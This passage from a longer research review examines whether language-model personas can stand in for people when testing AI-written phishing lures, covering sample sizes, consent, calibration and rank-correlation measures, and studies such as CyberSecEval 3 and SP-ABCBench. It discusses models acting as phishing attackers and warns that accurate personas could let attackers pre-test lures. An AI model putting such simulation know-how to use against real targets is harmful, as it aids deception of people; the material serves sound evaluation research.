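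The team should put all of this in a written plan before anyone looks at the human results. Li and colleagues tested twelve models and four types of persona, which makes 48 possible combinations. A team that tried them all on a few lures would probably find one that matched people well by luck, so it should use some lures to develop the simulation and others to test it. New lures are safest, because a model's training data may include published ones and the results of the studies that used them.

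The plan also has to cover refusals. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, about 28% of the Chinese conversations and 21% of the English ones ended in an error, mostly because a model's safety rules had interrupted the role-play. The success rates were 4.1% and 5.4% of all conversations, or about 5.7% and 6.8% with the errors excluded. A model refusing to continue is different from a persona deciding not to click, so the team should report refusals separately and state in advance which rate it will compare with the human one.

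### How many people the test needs

Human participants are the expensive part of a matched test, and their number depends on the differences that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people for each lure. About 280 people per lure are enough to separate 10% from 4%, which is close to the difference between the personalised and generic model-written lures at TU Braunschweig. Separating 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 per lure. The two types of generic lure in that study had click rates of 4.1% and 3.7%, and it would take roughly 37,000 people per lure to establish which was really better. Researchers who want to know whether personas rank lures correctly should therefore choose lures that differ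 a lot in strength. Otherwise they won't know the correct human order.

These figures are for a design in which each lure goes to different people. Sending several lures to the same people usually reduces the number of people needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. It also provides more than one response for judging each persona, but participants may become suspicious.

Showing that people and personas click equally often requires a different calculation, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The team needs an *equivalence test*, in which it chooses a margin in advance and tries to show that the true difference lies within it. If both true click rates are 10%, the team needs about 620 people and 620 personas to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within five percentage points of each other. For a margin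 of two points, it needs about 3,850 of each.

Per-persona agreement depends mainly on how many people click. At a 4% click rate, about eleven of 280 people would click a lure. A persona that predicted six of those clicks would look quite different from one that predicted nine, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Consent, debriefing and privacy

Participants in a matched test risk being both deceived and modelled by researchers. Researchers can explain the modelling fully at the start, by telling participants that their answers will be used to simulate how they handle email. Telling them about the lures would change the results, so consent to the deception has to be less specific. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* agreed to judge the quality and suspiciousness of emails, without knowing that the study was about phishing written by AI. Those who misjudged malicious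 emails received automated feedback at the end on how to recognise such emails.

An ethics paper, *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), includes a scenario that resembles a matched test. A university's software engineers tell staff about three phishing exercises beforehand and collect only anonymous results. The administration finds the exercises too simple, so the engineers train a language model on the staff's own correspondence and use it to send personalised lures that link to a copy of the university's website. They again record only anonymous totals. The anonymity protects staff from being singled out for clicking, but it doesn't address the use of their private mail to train a model. That mail includes messages from people outside the university, who had no say in how it was used.

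A matched test that measures per-persona agreement can't be fully anonymous, because somebody has to connect each persona with the right person's clicks. The team can give every participant a random code, store the list of names elsewhere, and destroy that list once the two sets of results are linked. The fake login page should record that someone submitted information without keeping what they typed.

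The personas need as much protection as the results. If a persona accurately predicts which lures a person will fall for, an attacker could privately test thousands of messages on it to find the ones most likely to deceive that person. The team should run personas on its own computers or through a provider that doesn't keep the data, and employers should never see individual results. At the debriefing, participants should learn which emails were fake and what went into their persona, and they should be able to have their results and persona deleted.

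### What existing simulators were compared with

Asfour and Murillo (2023), in *Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses to social engineering*, gave GPT-4 different Big Five personalities and had it respond to phishing emails. The Big Five is a standard psychological model that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, built a system called SE-VSim to simulate conversations in which the attacker poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency. These and later simulators use human data, but none has been shown to use responses from people who received the same lures.

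| Study | Who plays the recipient | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Asfour and Murillo | GPT-4 with Big Five traits | None described in the abstract |
| Kumarage and colleagues (SE-VSim) | Open-source models with Big Five traits | Two people's ratings of the conversations, and published research on personality |
| Asadi and colleagues ("crash dummies") | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, with personas from 35 articles | Planned checks by human evaluators and a planned comparison with three security analysts |
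| Tewari and colleagues (PhishSim) | A simulated victim that can submit credentials on a malicious site | None described in the abstract |
| *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* | Eight models playing one ordinary user | Two people's checks of how each conversation ended |
| Miao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with personas from Enron | About 34,000 real emails from 149 employees |

Asfour and Murillo concluded that models can simulate human responses realistically and that some personality traits make people more susceptible. A simulated response is realistic if it matches what people with those traits would have done with the same email, and we can't tell that from its plausibility alone.

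Kumarage and colleagues generated 900 malicious conversations and 450 harmless ones, then compared which personalities gave in with published findings on people. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated how far each malicious conversation had succeeded. Their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which means the outcomes were clear but doesn't show that real people would have produced them. Highly agreeable victims were more vulnerable, as earlier studies would suggest. So were highly conscientious ones, which the researchers explain by citing evidence that conscientious people follow rules and instructions. But the same paper's review of earlier work lists *low* conscientiousness as a risk factor for phishing. If published research can support either result, agreement with it is weak evidence. The comparison would have been a real test if the researchers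 had written down a prediction beforehand.

The "crash dummies" proposal, presented at a 2025 symposium on usable privacy and security, measures whether a model stays true to its persona. Asadi and colleagues score each persona from 1 to 5 on attributes such as risk tolerance. A language model then scores the persona's behaviour on the same attributes, and the researchers compare the two lists using *cosine similarity*, which depends on the relative sizes of the scores in each list but not on their overall level. The measure could therefore miss personas that exaggerate all their traits equally. For example, a persona with a score of 1 on every attribute would get a perfect result if it behaved like a 5 on every attribute. Even a better measure of this kind would show only that the model had followed its description. The early results came from three personas played by Grok 3.

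*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* warns against treating its success rates as estimates of how well scams work on people, and suggests human studies to test whether the patterns in its 18,648 conversations match human responses. Human participants checked whether the simulated victim had complied, which makes the outcome data more reliable but does not make the victim's behavior more realistic.

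Miao and colleagues had the most detailed human records, but these show how Enron's staff wrote to one another between 2000 and 2002. Nobody at Enron received the simulated lures, so there are no human responses to compare. The main phishing results are also hard to convert into click rates because Miao and colleagues reported them as the *AUC*, a measure of how well recipients told phishing from legitimate mail, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.81 when the lure came from an account attacking random colleagues and 0.46 when it appeared to come from a manager two levels up. If each decision is a simple yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of lures rejected and the share of legitimate emails accepted. An AUC of 0.81 could therefore mean that recipients fell for 38% of the lures and trusted all legitimate mail, or that they fell for none and rejected 38% of the legitimate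 mail.

The developers of Bot Wars, a phone-scam simulator, checked 3,200 simulated dialogues against 179 hours of recordings of human scam-baiting, according to *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026). Scam-baiters pretend to be taken in to waste a scammer's time. Their recordings are a good standard for Bot Wars, which was built to do the same, but they contain no information about how often genuine targets comply.

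*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested both people and models on phishing, but on different tasks. The researchers sent emails to 112 people and counted clicks, then tested whether versions of GPT, Claude, PaLM and LLaMA, acting as advisers to a recipient, could identify phishing emails and recommend what to do. Other researchers have predicted how individual people judge emails, which is closer to a matched test but leaves out clicking and disclosure.

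Matched tests are more common outside phishing. Hullman and colleagues list several, including one that compared how much money people and language models sent to a partner in a trust game. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) is perhaps the closest in form to a phishing test. It compared where people and simulated users first clicked when given a task on a web interface. People's first clicks covered an average of nine different places per task, while the simulated users' covered only about five. The places also ranked differently in popularity, and the researchers concluded that the simulated clicks were not a reliable guide to human ones. The result may not carry over to phishing, because those users were trying to find the right link, whereas a phishing target has to decide whether to follow one at all.

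## Do simulated targets give in as often as people?

Without a matched phishing test, the closest evidence comes from customer service, where researchers have compared how often an AI agent successfully handled requests from simulated customers and from real people. The agent succeeded more often with most simulated customers than with people. The size of the gap depended on the model playing the customer, its instructions and which people the researchers used for comparison.

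These studies can show how wrong simulated rates can be, but they simulate customers, who want the agent to succeed. A phishing target loses if the attacker succeeds, so the studies can't show whether rates for simulated phishing targets would be wrong in the same direction.

### Three measures of the gap

Suppose that an evaluator tests *n* lures, that a share *h*ᵢ of people give in to lure *i*, and that a share *s*ᵢ of personas do. The *signed gap* for that lure is *s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, which is positive when personas give in too often and negative when they give in too rarely. Its average over all lures is

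mean signed gap = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ).

The *mean absolute gap* ignores the direction of each error:

mean absolute gap = (1/*n*) × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|.

The third measure, *calibration error*, first sorts the lures into levels of difficulty and then compares the two success rates within each level:

calibration error = Σ *w*ₖ × |*S*ₖ − *H*ₖ|.

Here *S*ₖ and *H*ₖ are the simulated and human rates at level *k*, and *w*ₖ is that level's share of the human responses.

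In the earlier example with lures A to D, the personas clicked too often on every lure, so the mean signed gap and the mean absolute gap were both 37 points. The measures come apart when the errors have opposite signs, as in this invented case:

| Lure | Level | People who click | Personas that click | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Weak | 4% | 14% | +10 points |
| F | Weak | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
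| G | Strong | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| H | Strong | 18% | 8% | −10 points |

People and personas both click on 10% of the emails overall, so the mean signed gap is zero. But the mean absolute gap is 6 points per lure. The calibration error is 4 points, because the personas' click rate is 4 points too high on weak lures (9% against 5%) and 4 points too low on strong ones (11% against 15%). The calibration error is smaller than the mean absolute gap because errors in opposite directions can cancel among lures of the same strength.

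Small samples also inflate the last two measures. If 100 people and 100 personas all had a 10% chance of clicking on a lure, the two groups' click rates would still differ by about 3.4 percentage points on average. A fair test therefore compares the gap between personas and people with the gap between two groups of people, rather than with zero.

### Errors that cancel in an average

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as exchanging a keyboard. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the right state and tells the customer everything the task requires. A second language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the role, and gave each person four tasks. GPT-4o was the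 agent throughout and also played the simulated customer in the main comparison.

The researchers ran all 115 retail tasks five times with the simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success levels from 0% to 100%, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall rates differed by only 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

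Among white US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, the errors cancelled almost completely in the overall success rate. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of them, within a point of its rate with simulated targets, but the calibration error was 11.7 points.

Part of the error at the extremes comes from how the researchers formed the levels. If the simulated rate is 0%, the human rate can only be equal or higher. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time in the long run also has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the hardest group by chance. These effects can't easily explain the 21-point overestimate at the 60% level. A phishing evaluator could avoid the problem by sorting the lures with one set of responses and measuring the gap with another.

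The same simulated customer matched some groups of people less closely than others. With Black US participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time and the calibration error rose to 20.3 points. A calibration error measured on one workforce may therefore overstate or understate the error for another.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator updated the simulated target between tests of two equally capable attacker models, their success rates could differ by this much.

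### Customers who are too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people in the United States, all playing customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. Three different people attempted each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

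The researchers also counted words and phrases in the customers' messages. The differences between people and GPT-4o were large.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier needed eight messages, giving details in fragments and only when asked. GPT-4o supplied the same details in full sentences and needed three. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent because they volunteer information, put up with mistakes and rarely show frustration.

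The counts are approximate, because a word list can't detect whether a customer changed approach in response to an error. The people were also playing a role, with no money of their own at stake. The researchers kept only conversations that GPT-5 rated as good role-play, which may have removed some of the least cooperative participants and made the gap look smaller than it is.

Four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour erred in the other direction, all producing success rates below the human one. The researchers attribute this to trouble following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism. Confusion could likewise stop a simulated phishing target from clicking, even if the target isn't cautious.

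Calibration error ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points across the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error, the same as between one group of people and another. But it scored only 60.3 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, which combines behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. A simulator can evidently get the success rate about right while behaving quite unlike a person, and there is less reason to expect such a match to hold for new tasks or lures.

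The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. In a test on 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

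### Disclosing before anyone asks

Overly cooperative simulated targets are especially a problem for a phishing test when they volunteer information. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran seven simulated customers on 375 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The customers had written instructions not to disclose a piece of information until the agent asked for it. Disclosing it too early was still their most common failure, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which they strayed from their goal.

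Premature disclosure hardly affected the agent's success rate, lowering it by 4.3 points on average, while straying from the goal lowered it by 51.5 points. In a phishing test, however, the disclosure may itself be the outcome. If a persona opens a conversation by giving its date of birth, that would count as a success for an attacker model that did nothing to obtain it. Evaluators should therefore record whether the attacker asked for the information and report unprompted disclosures separately.

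Jain and Sandhu measured whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, not whether they resembled people, who also sometimes volunteer information. Their results do confirm that the choice of simulator matters, since the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending only on which model played the customer.

### How far instructions can move the rate

Instructions can change a model's response to phishing even more than the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested this with PhishNChips, a benchmark for AI agents that decide whether to follow or block the links in emails. The study covered eleven models, ten sets of instructions and 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. The agents protect a user's mailbox and do not simulate a person, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate human click rates.

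GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they put efficiency first. Across the eleven models, the same change raised the average rate from 7% to 55%. The cautious agents also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails, which partly explains their low rate.

An evaluator could probably produce almost any click rate by rewording a persona's instructions. This is another reason to test the final wording on lures that weren't used to choose it.

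### Why the rates might be wrong

Researchers have proposed several reasons why simulated people respond differently from real ones. Some of these reasons would make simulated people give in too often, and others too rarely.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on click or disclosure rates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened suspicion | Lower | Found in models that judge emails, but not tested against people's clicks |
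| Safety training | Lower if models refuse, higher if they are too helpful | Refusals are documented, but the effect of training is conjecture |
| Cooperativeness | Higher | Found in customer service, but conjecture for phishing |
| Full attention to every email | Higher per delivered email, perhaps lower per opened email | The first effect is arithmetic and the second is conjecture |
| No competing work | Lower | Conjecture |
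| Near-unanimous answers | Closer to 0% or 100% | Found in surveys, but not tested on lures |

Simulated users can show blanket distrust. In one privacy test by Li and colleagues, 99 or 100 out of 100 gave false information whether or not a website linked to a privacy policy. Language models can be similarly suspicious of email. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people missed fewer phishing emails when a model helped them, which the researchers credit partly to the model treating emails as suspicious unless proven otherwise. But the task itself can create suspicion. Even without the model, participants caught 91% of the phishing emails, because they had been asked to find them. Researchers may also write suspicion into the prompt. Miao and colleagues did this to reproduce real caution, but they had no human click rate to base the amount on.

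**Safety training.** *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* leaves conversations that ended in refusals or other errors out of its detailed analysis. If the refusals were concentrated in the most blatant scams, the remaining success rate would describe a milder set of lures than the researchers started with. Besides causing refusals, training may make simulated targets too eager to reply, as Miao and colleagues suspect it did with their agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues more broadly that training models to be less biased or more rational can make them worse at simulating people. None of these studies tested the effect of safety training directly by giving the same persona and lures to a model before and after it.

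The best-supported claim on the list is that simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. It is less certain that this causes the higher success rates. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, or from 45 conversations to 42 if they again ran each task five times. The calibration error shrank for the African American Vernacular English speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but grew for the Standard American English speakers and for Nigerians. Politeness is only one part of cooperation, so the test doesn't rule out cooperativeness as the cause. If the tendency carries over to phishing, it should matter most in conversations, where the attacker makes direct requests. A persona could then click on too few links because it is suspicious of emails, but still disclose too much in a chat.

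Half of the recipients in the lateral phishing study never opened the email, so a persona that always read it and behaved like the people who opened it would click about twice as often as recipients in general. Reading every word might also lower the click rate, if the model notices a mismatched address that a person would skim past, but nobody appears to have measured this effect with personas.

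Simulated targets may give in less often than people because they have no competing work. *Engineered Persuasion* cites earlier research in which workload and time pressure affect how susceptible people are. A persona has neither, and telling it that it is busy does not make it read less of the message. Asking for human-like limits can even make personas less likely to disclose information. When Li and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged everyday trade-offs between effort, convenience and risk, 90 of 100 simulated users declined to disclose sensitive information, compared with 79 under the ordinary prompt. An evaluator could test the explanation more directly by giving people and personas the same lures with few or many other tasks to finish, and checking whether the extra work changes both click rates by the same amount.

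*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed a collection of social science studies and found that a model's answers typically varied about half as much as people's (the median ratio of standard deviations was 0.49). For 28 outcomes, every simulated person gave the same answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a similar pattern in questions about abortion and immigration, where models often gave a group's majority opinion far more uniformly than its real members did.

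*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* notes that too little variation can be harmless if the average is right. That doesn't apply to clicks on a single lure, because the variation in a yes-or-no outcome depends entirely on its rate. At a click rate of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.30 when the rate is 10%. Halving it to 0.15 would require a click rate of about 2% or 98%. Since most people don't click on most lures, personas that exaggerate the majority response will click too rarely on them.

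The average click rate over many lures could still match the human average even if the rates for individual lures don't. Suppose ten lures each have a human click rate of 10%, and every persona clicks on the same one and ignores the other nine. The overall rate is 10% for both groups, but their rates on each lure differ by an average of 18 points.

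## Do simulated targets put lures in the same order as people?

Nobody appears to have tested this with phishing. In other kinds of experiment, language models have often predicted which message or treatment would work better, even when they were badly wrong about how much better. This is encouraging for evaluators who only need a ranking. But in one privacy experiment, rewriting the personas reversed the order of the two conditions.

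### Two rank correlations

A *rank correlation* measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. In this invented example with five lures, rank 1 is the weakest lure.

| Lure | People who click | Human rank | Personas that click | Simulated rank | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3% | 1 | 12% | 1 | 0 |
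| K | 6% | 2 | 25% | 3 | −1 |
| L | 9% | 3 | 21% | 2 | 1 |
| M | 14% | 4 | 40% | 4 | 0 |
| N | 20% | 5 | 55% | 5 | 0 |

*Spearman's correlation* (*ρ*) uses the differences between the ranks. For *n* lures without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

*Kendall's correlation* (*τ*) compares the lures two at a time. Five lures make ten pairs. The personas put nine of them in the same order as people and one, K and L, in the opposite order, so

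*τ* = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

Kendall's version is easier to interpret, because without ties the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + *τ*)/2, or 90% here. Both versions fall further when distant lures are swapped than when neighbours are. If the personas had instead swapped J and N, the weakest and strongest lures, Spearman's correlation would be −0.6 and Kendall's −0.4.

Many studies report the ordinary correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how close the values themselves come to a straight line. A high *r* usually means the order is similar, but a single very strong lure can make *r* high even if the other lures are in the wrong order.

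### Ties, noise and easy comparisons

Simulated targets often give near-unanimous answers, which can produce ties. Suppose that people click on lures A to D at the earlier rates of 2, 5, 10 and 20%, but that no personas click on A, B or C and all of them click on D. The personas put three of the six pairs in the right order and leave the other three tied. A common version of Kendall's correlation, called *τ*-b, adjusts for this:

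*τ*-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)) = (3 − 0) / √(6 × 3) ≈ 0.71.

Here *C* and *D* are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders, *N* is the number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of ties among people and personas. A correlation of 0.71 can make a simulator seem accurate even if it can't distinguish a lure that fools 2% of people from one that fools 10%. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of ties. Repeating each response many times will break some ties, although small differences between the resulting rates may be noise.

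The human order is uncertain too. If two lures have true click rates of 8% and 10%, and 280 people receive each one, the 8% lure will get more clicks about one time in five. With five lures whose true rates are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%, even a simulator that reproduced the true order exactly would have an average Kendall correlation of just under 0.6 with the order observed from 280 people per lure. A research team can estimate this maximum average correlation by randomly splitting its participants in two and correlating the orders from the two halves. The estimate will be somewhat too low, because each half is smaller than the full sample.

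A set that contains very weak and very strong lures has the opposite effect and makes the simulator look better than it is. Suppose three lures have click rates of around 2% and three have rates of around 20%. A simulator that recognises which group a lure belongs to, but orders the lures within each group at random, will have an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 and an average Kendall correlation of 0.6. It might tell the groups apart by noticing that some lures are full of spelling mistakes. Capable attacker models are unlikely to make such mistakes, so an evaluator probably wants to rank lures of similar strength, which this simulator does no better than chance. Correlations within each group would reveal this.

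A simulator is also more likely to match the human order by luck when there are few lures. Four lures can be put in 24 different orders, so a simulator that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right. If a team tested all 48 combinations of model and persona type from Li and colleagues' benchmark on four lures, it should expect two perfect orders on average even if every combination ranked the lures at random. With five lures, the chance of a perfect order falls to 1 in 120, but the chance of a Kendall correlation of at least 0.8 is still 1 in 24.

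### Disclosure experiments in SP-ABCBench

SP-ABCBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in February 2026, contains some of the closest evidence on disclosure. They ran it on three versions of GPT-4.1, four configurations of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash and 3.0 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Maverick. Average scores ranged from 50 for GPT-4.1 to 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These scores mostly reflect survey answers, because 19 of the 30 tests compare those answers or the relationships between them, and only 11 concern behaviour.

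Each behaviour test compares how often simulated people do something under two conditions, for example how often they disclose information to a casual-looking website and to a professional-looking one. This is like ranking two lures. A simulator that guesses will get the order right half the time, so no single test is strong evidence.

The score for these tests depends on a ratio, *r* (not to be confused with the correlation coefficient). It is the simulated rate in the condition where the original study found more of the behaviour, divided by the simulated rate in the other condition. The published formula is

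score = 50 × *r*, if *r* is between 0 and 1;

score = 50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100, if *r* is above 1, with any ratio over 100 counted as 100.

| Simulated ratio | Simulated effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Wrong direction | 40 |
| 1 | None | 50 |
| 1.4 | Right direction, 40% higher | 54 |
| 10 | Right direction, ten times as high | 75 |
| 100 | Right direction, a hundred times as high | 100 |

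Li and colleagues describe the score as covering both the direction and the size of an effect, with 100 meaning perfect alignment. But the formula as printed omits the size of the human effect. If people were 1.4 times as likely to disclose something on the casual website, a simulator that reproduced this ratio exactly would score 54, and one that exaggerated it to 10 would score 75. The formulas for the other two kinds of test do measure the distance from the human result. A behaviour score could too, for example by comparing the logarithms of the simulated and human ratios.

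A behaviour score of 50 therefore means that the simulated people showed no effect. The median score was 51.5, a ratio of about 1.15, so in at least half of the results the simulated people showed only a small effect in the right direction, no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction.

Some personas responded strongly in the privacy-policy test. In the original study, people disclosed more when a website linked to its privacy policy. Personas described by their general attitudes to security and privacy almost always lied, with or without the link. Among personas with traits written for the scenario, 100 out of 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. Some said the link made them comfortable using their real names.

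The direction is right, and Li and colleagues say that the result closely matches the published effect, but the score can't confirm how close the match is. If the score is based on false answers, the ratio is 100/21, or about 4.8, and the score is 67. If it is based on true answers, the rates are 0% and 79%, the ratio is infinite, and the score would presumably be 100. The second method would give the same score if only one of the 100 personas who saw the link answered honestly, provided that everyone without the link lied. It is also hard to believe that everyone in a human sample would lie to a website because it had no link.

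The same type of persona failed badly in the test of casual and professional websites, where people in the original study disclosed more on the casual one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played personas with only demographic details, it scored 76, meaning it disclosed about eleven times as often on the casual website. With scenario-specific traits, the same model scored 1, meaning it disclosed almost exclusively on the professional one. These personas distrusted the casual website because they didn't know who was asking the questions.

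The same persona type ordered the two conditions correctly in one disclosure test and incorrectly in another. An evaluator who chose a persona type because it ranked workplace notices correctly would therefore have little reason to trust its ranking of chat messages or prize offers without testing those too.

### Right order, wrong size

The largest test of whether a model can predict the effects of different messages comes from social science. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 US survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans in advance, and used nationally representative samples. The team had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond under each condition, then calculated the effects by comparing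 the simulated responses.

Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between the predicted and real effects at roughly 0.85, the higher of the two figures mentioned earlier. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. The correlation also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply reproducing results from that data.

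However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. In an article about the study, the economist Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, puts the overestimate at around a factor of two. Doubling every effect would leave a ranking unchanged, but doubling some and quadrupling others could change the order.

One reason to expect a lower correlation for phishing lures is that the 469 effects came from experiments on different subjects, and a model can do well across such a collection partly by predicting which experiments have large effects. Ranking lures is more like ranking the treatments in a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments for the same purpose. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations, although they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

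Survey participants are also answering questions, whereas phishing targets are deciding what to do with an email. The closest evidence on real clicks is about news headlines. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* uses the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains thousands of experiments in which a news site tested different headlines for its stories. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each headline. An analysis of its predictions recovered only 39% of the effect that changing the headline had on people.

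The model thus made the differences between headlines too small, whereas GPT-4 had made the differences between survey treatments too large. The studies differ in their models, tasks and outcomes, so it isn't clear why the errors were in opposite directions. An evaluator can't assume that simulated targets exaggerate the differences between lures, so dividing every simulated difference by two could make the results less accurate.

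*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* looks at both order and size in the same data. Hoq and Weninger (2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw only the headlines, and the rest also saw AI-generated labels ranging from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The researchers turned each human response into a prompt containing the person's political affiliation, any other available demographic details, the headline and the label if there was one. Three models then rated the headlines.

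| Who gave the ratings | Correlation with people's changes | Gap between own side's and other side's headlines | Variance explained by seeing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.50 points | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.43 points | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.18 points | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | About 0 | 16.8% |

The correlations cover 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. For each one, Hoq and Weninger calculated how much the label changed the average rating among people and in the simulation. GPT-5.2 and Gemma have almost the same correlation, but GPT-5.2's changes were close in size to the human ones, while Gemma's were too small. Gemma also reproduced only about a third of the gap people showed between headlines that favoured their own side and those that favoured the other side.

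Llama had a fairly high correlation of 0.72, even though its ratings didn't depend on whether a headline favoured the participant's own side or the other. Part of that correlation probably comes from the labels, because any model that raises its rating when a label says "accurate" and lowers it when the label says "inaccurate" will get the direction of many changes right. A simulated phishing target could likewise rank a varied set of lures fairly well by responding to one obvious feature, such as an urgent deadline, while missing everything else that affects people.

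The labels explain a very large share of the variance in Llama's ratings, but this may exaggerate how far the ratings moved. If a model's ratings otherwise vary little, even a modest shift explains much of the variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers ran the other two models with the same settings and neither had an inflated figure.

The order of lures may also differ between groups of people, and models seem to be worse at predicting these differences. Hoq and Weninger cite replication work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In phishing, there would be a main effect if one lure worked better than another overall, and an interaction if its advantage depended on who received it. A simulator could therefore rank lures correctly for a whole company but incorrectly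 for its finance department.

A model that ranks messages well could also help attackers, as accurate personas could. According to Bickley, the social science study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. He points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose among existing ones.

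### An early benchmark and its 0.89 correlation

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) at Meta published one of the first benchmarks in which language models tried to phish simulated victims. They compared Llama 3 405B and 70B with GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B. One model invented victim profiles, another played the victims in conversation, and a judge model graded each attacker on 250 test cases.

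To check the judge, four people rated the conversations from ten test cases for each of the five models, without knowing which model had produced them. They used a five-point scale from very poor to excellent persuasion. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.89.

That figure measures how closely a model's grading of persuasion matches people's, and none of the four graders was a target of the attacks. Both the graders and the judge read conversations in which the victim was a language model, so, as with the simulators described earlier, their agreement doesn't show that a person would have reacted the same way. Wan and colleagues list as a limitation that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

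The range in the attackers' quality probably also raised the correlation. The human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 and Llama 3 405B 2.62, but Mixtral only 1.53. It is easier to agree that Mixtral was the weakest than to order the top two, and the researchers warn that the error bars on the human scores are probably wide because there were only four graders. All five attackers are now long out of date, so their order matters less than the method. A benchmark that used the same method today would still need to send its messages to people.

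### A simpler predictor to beat

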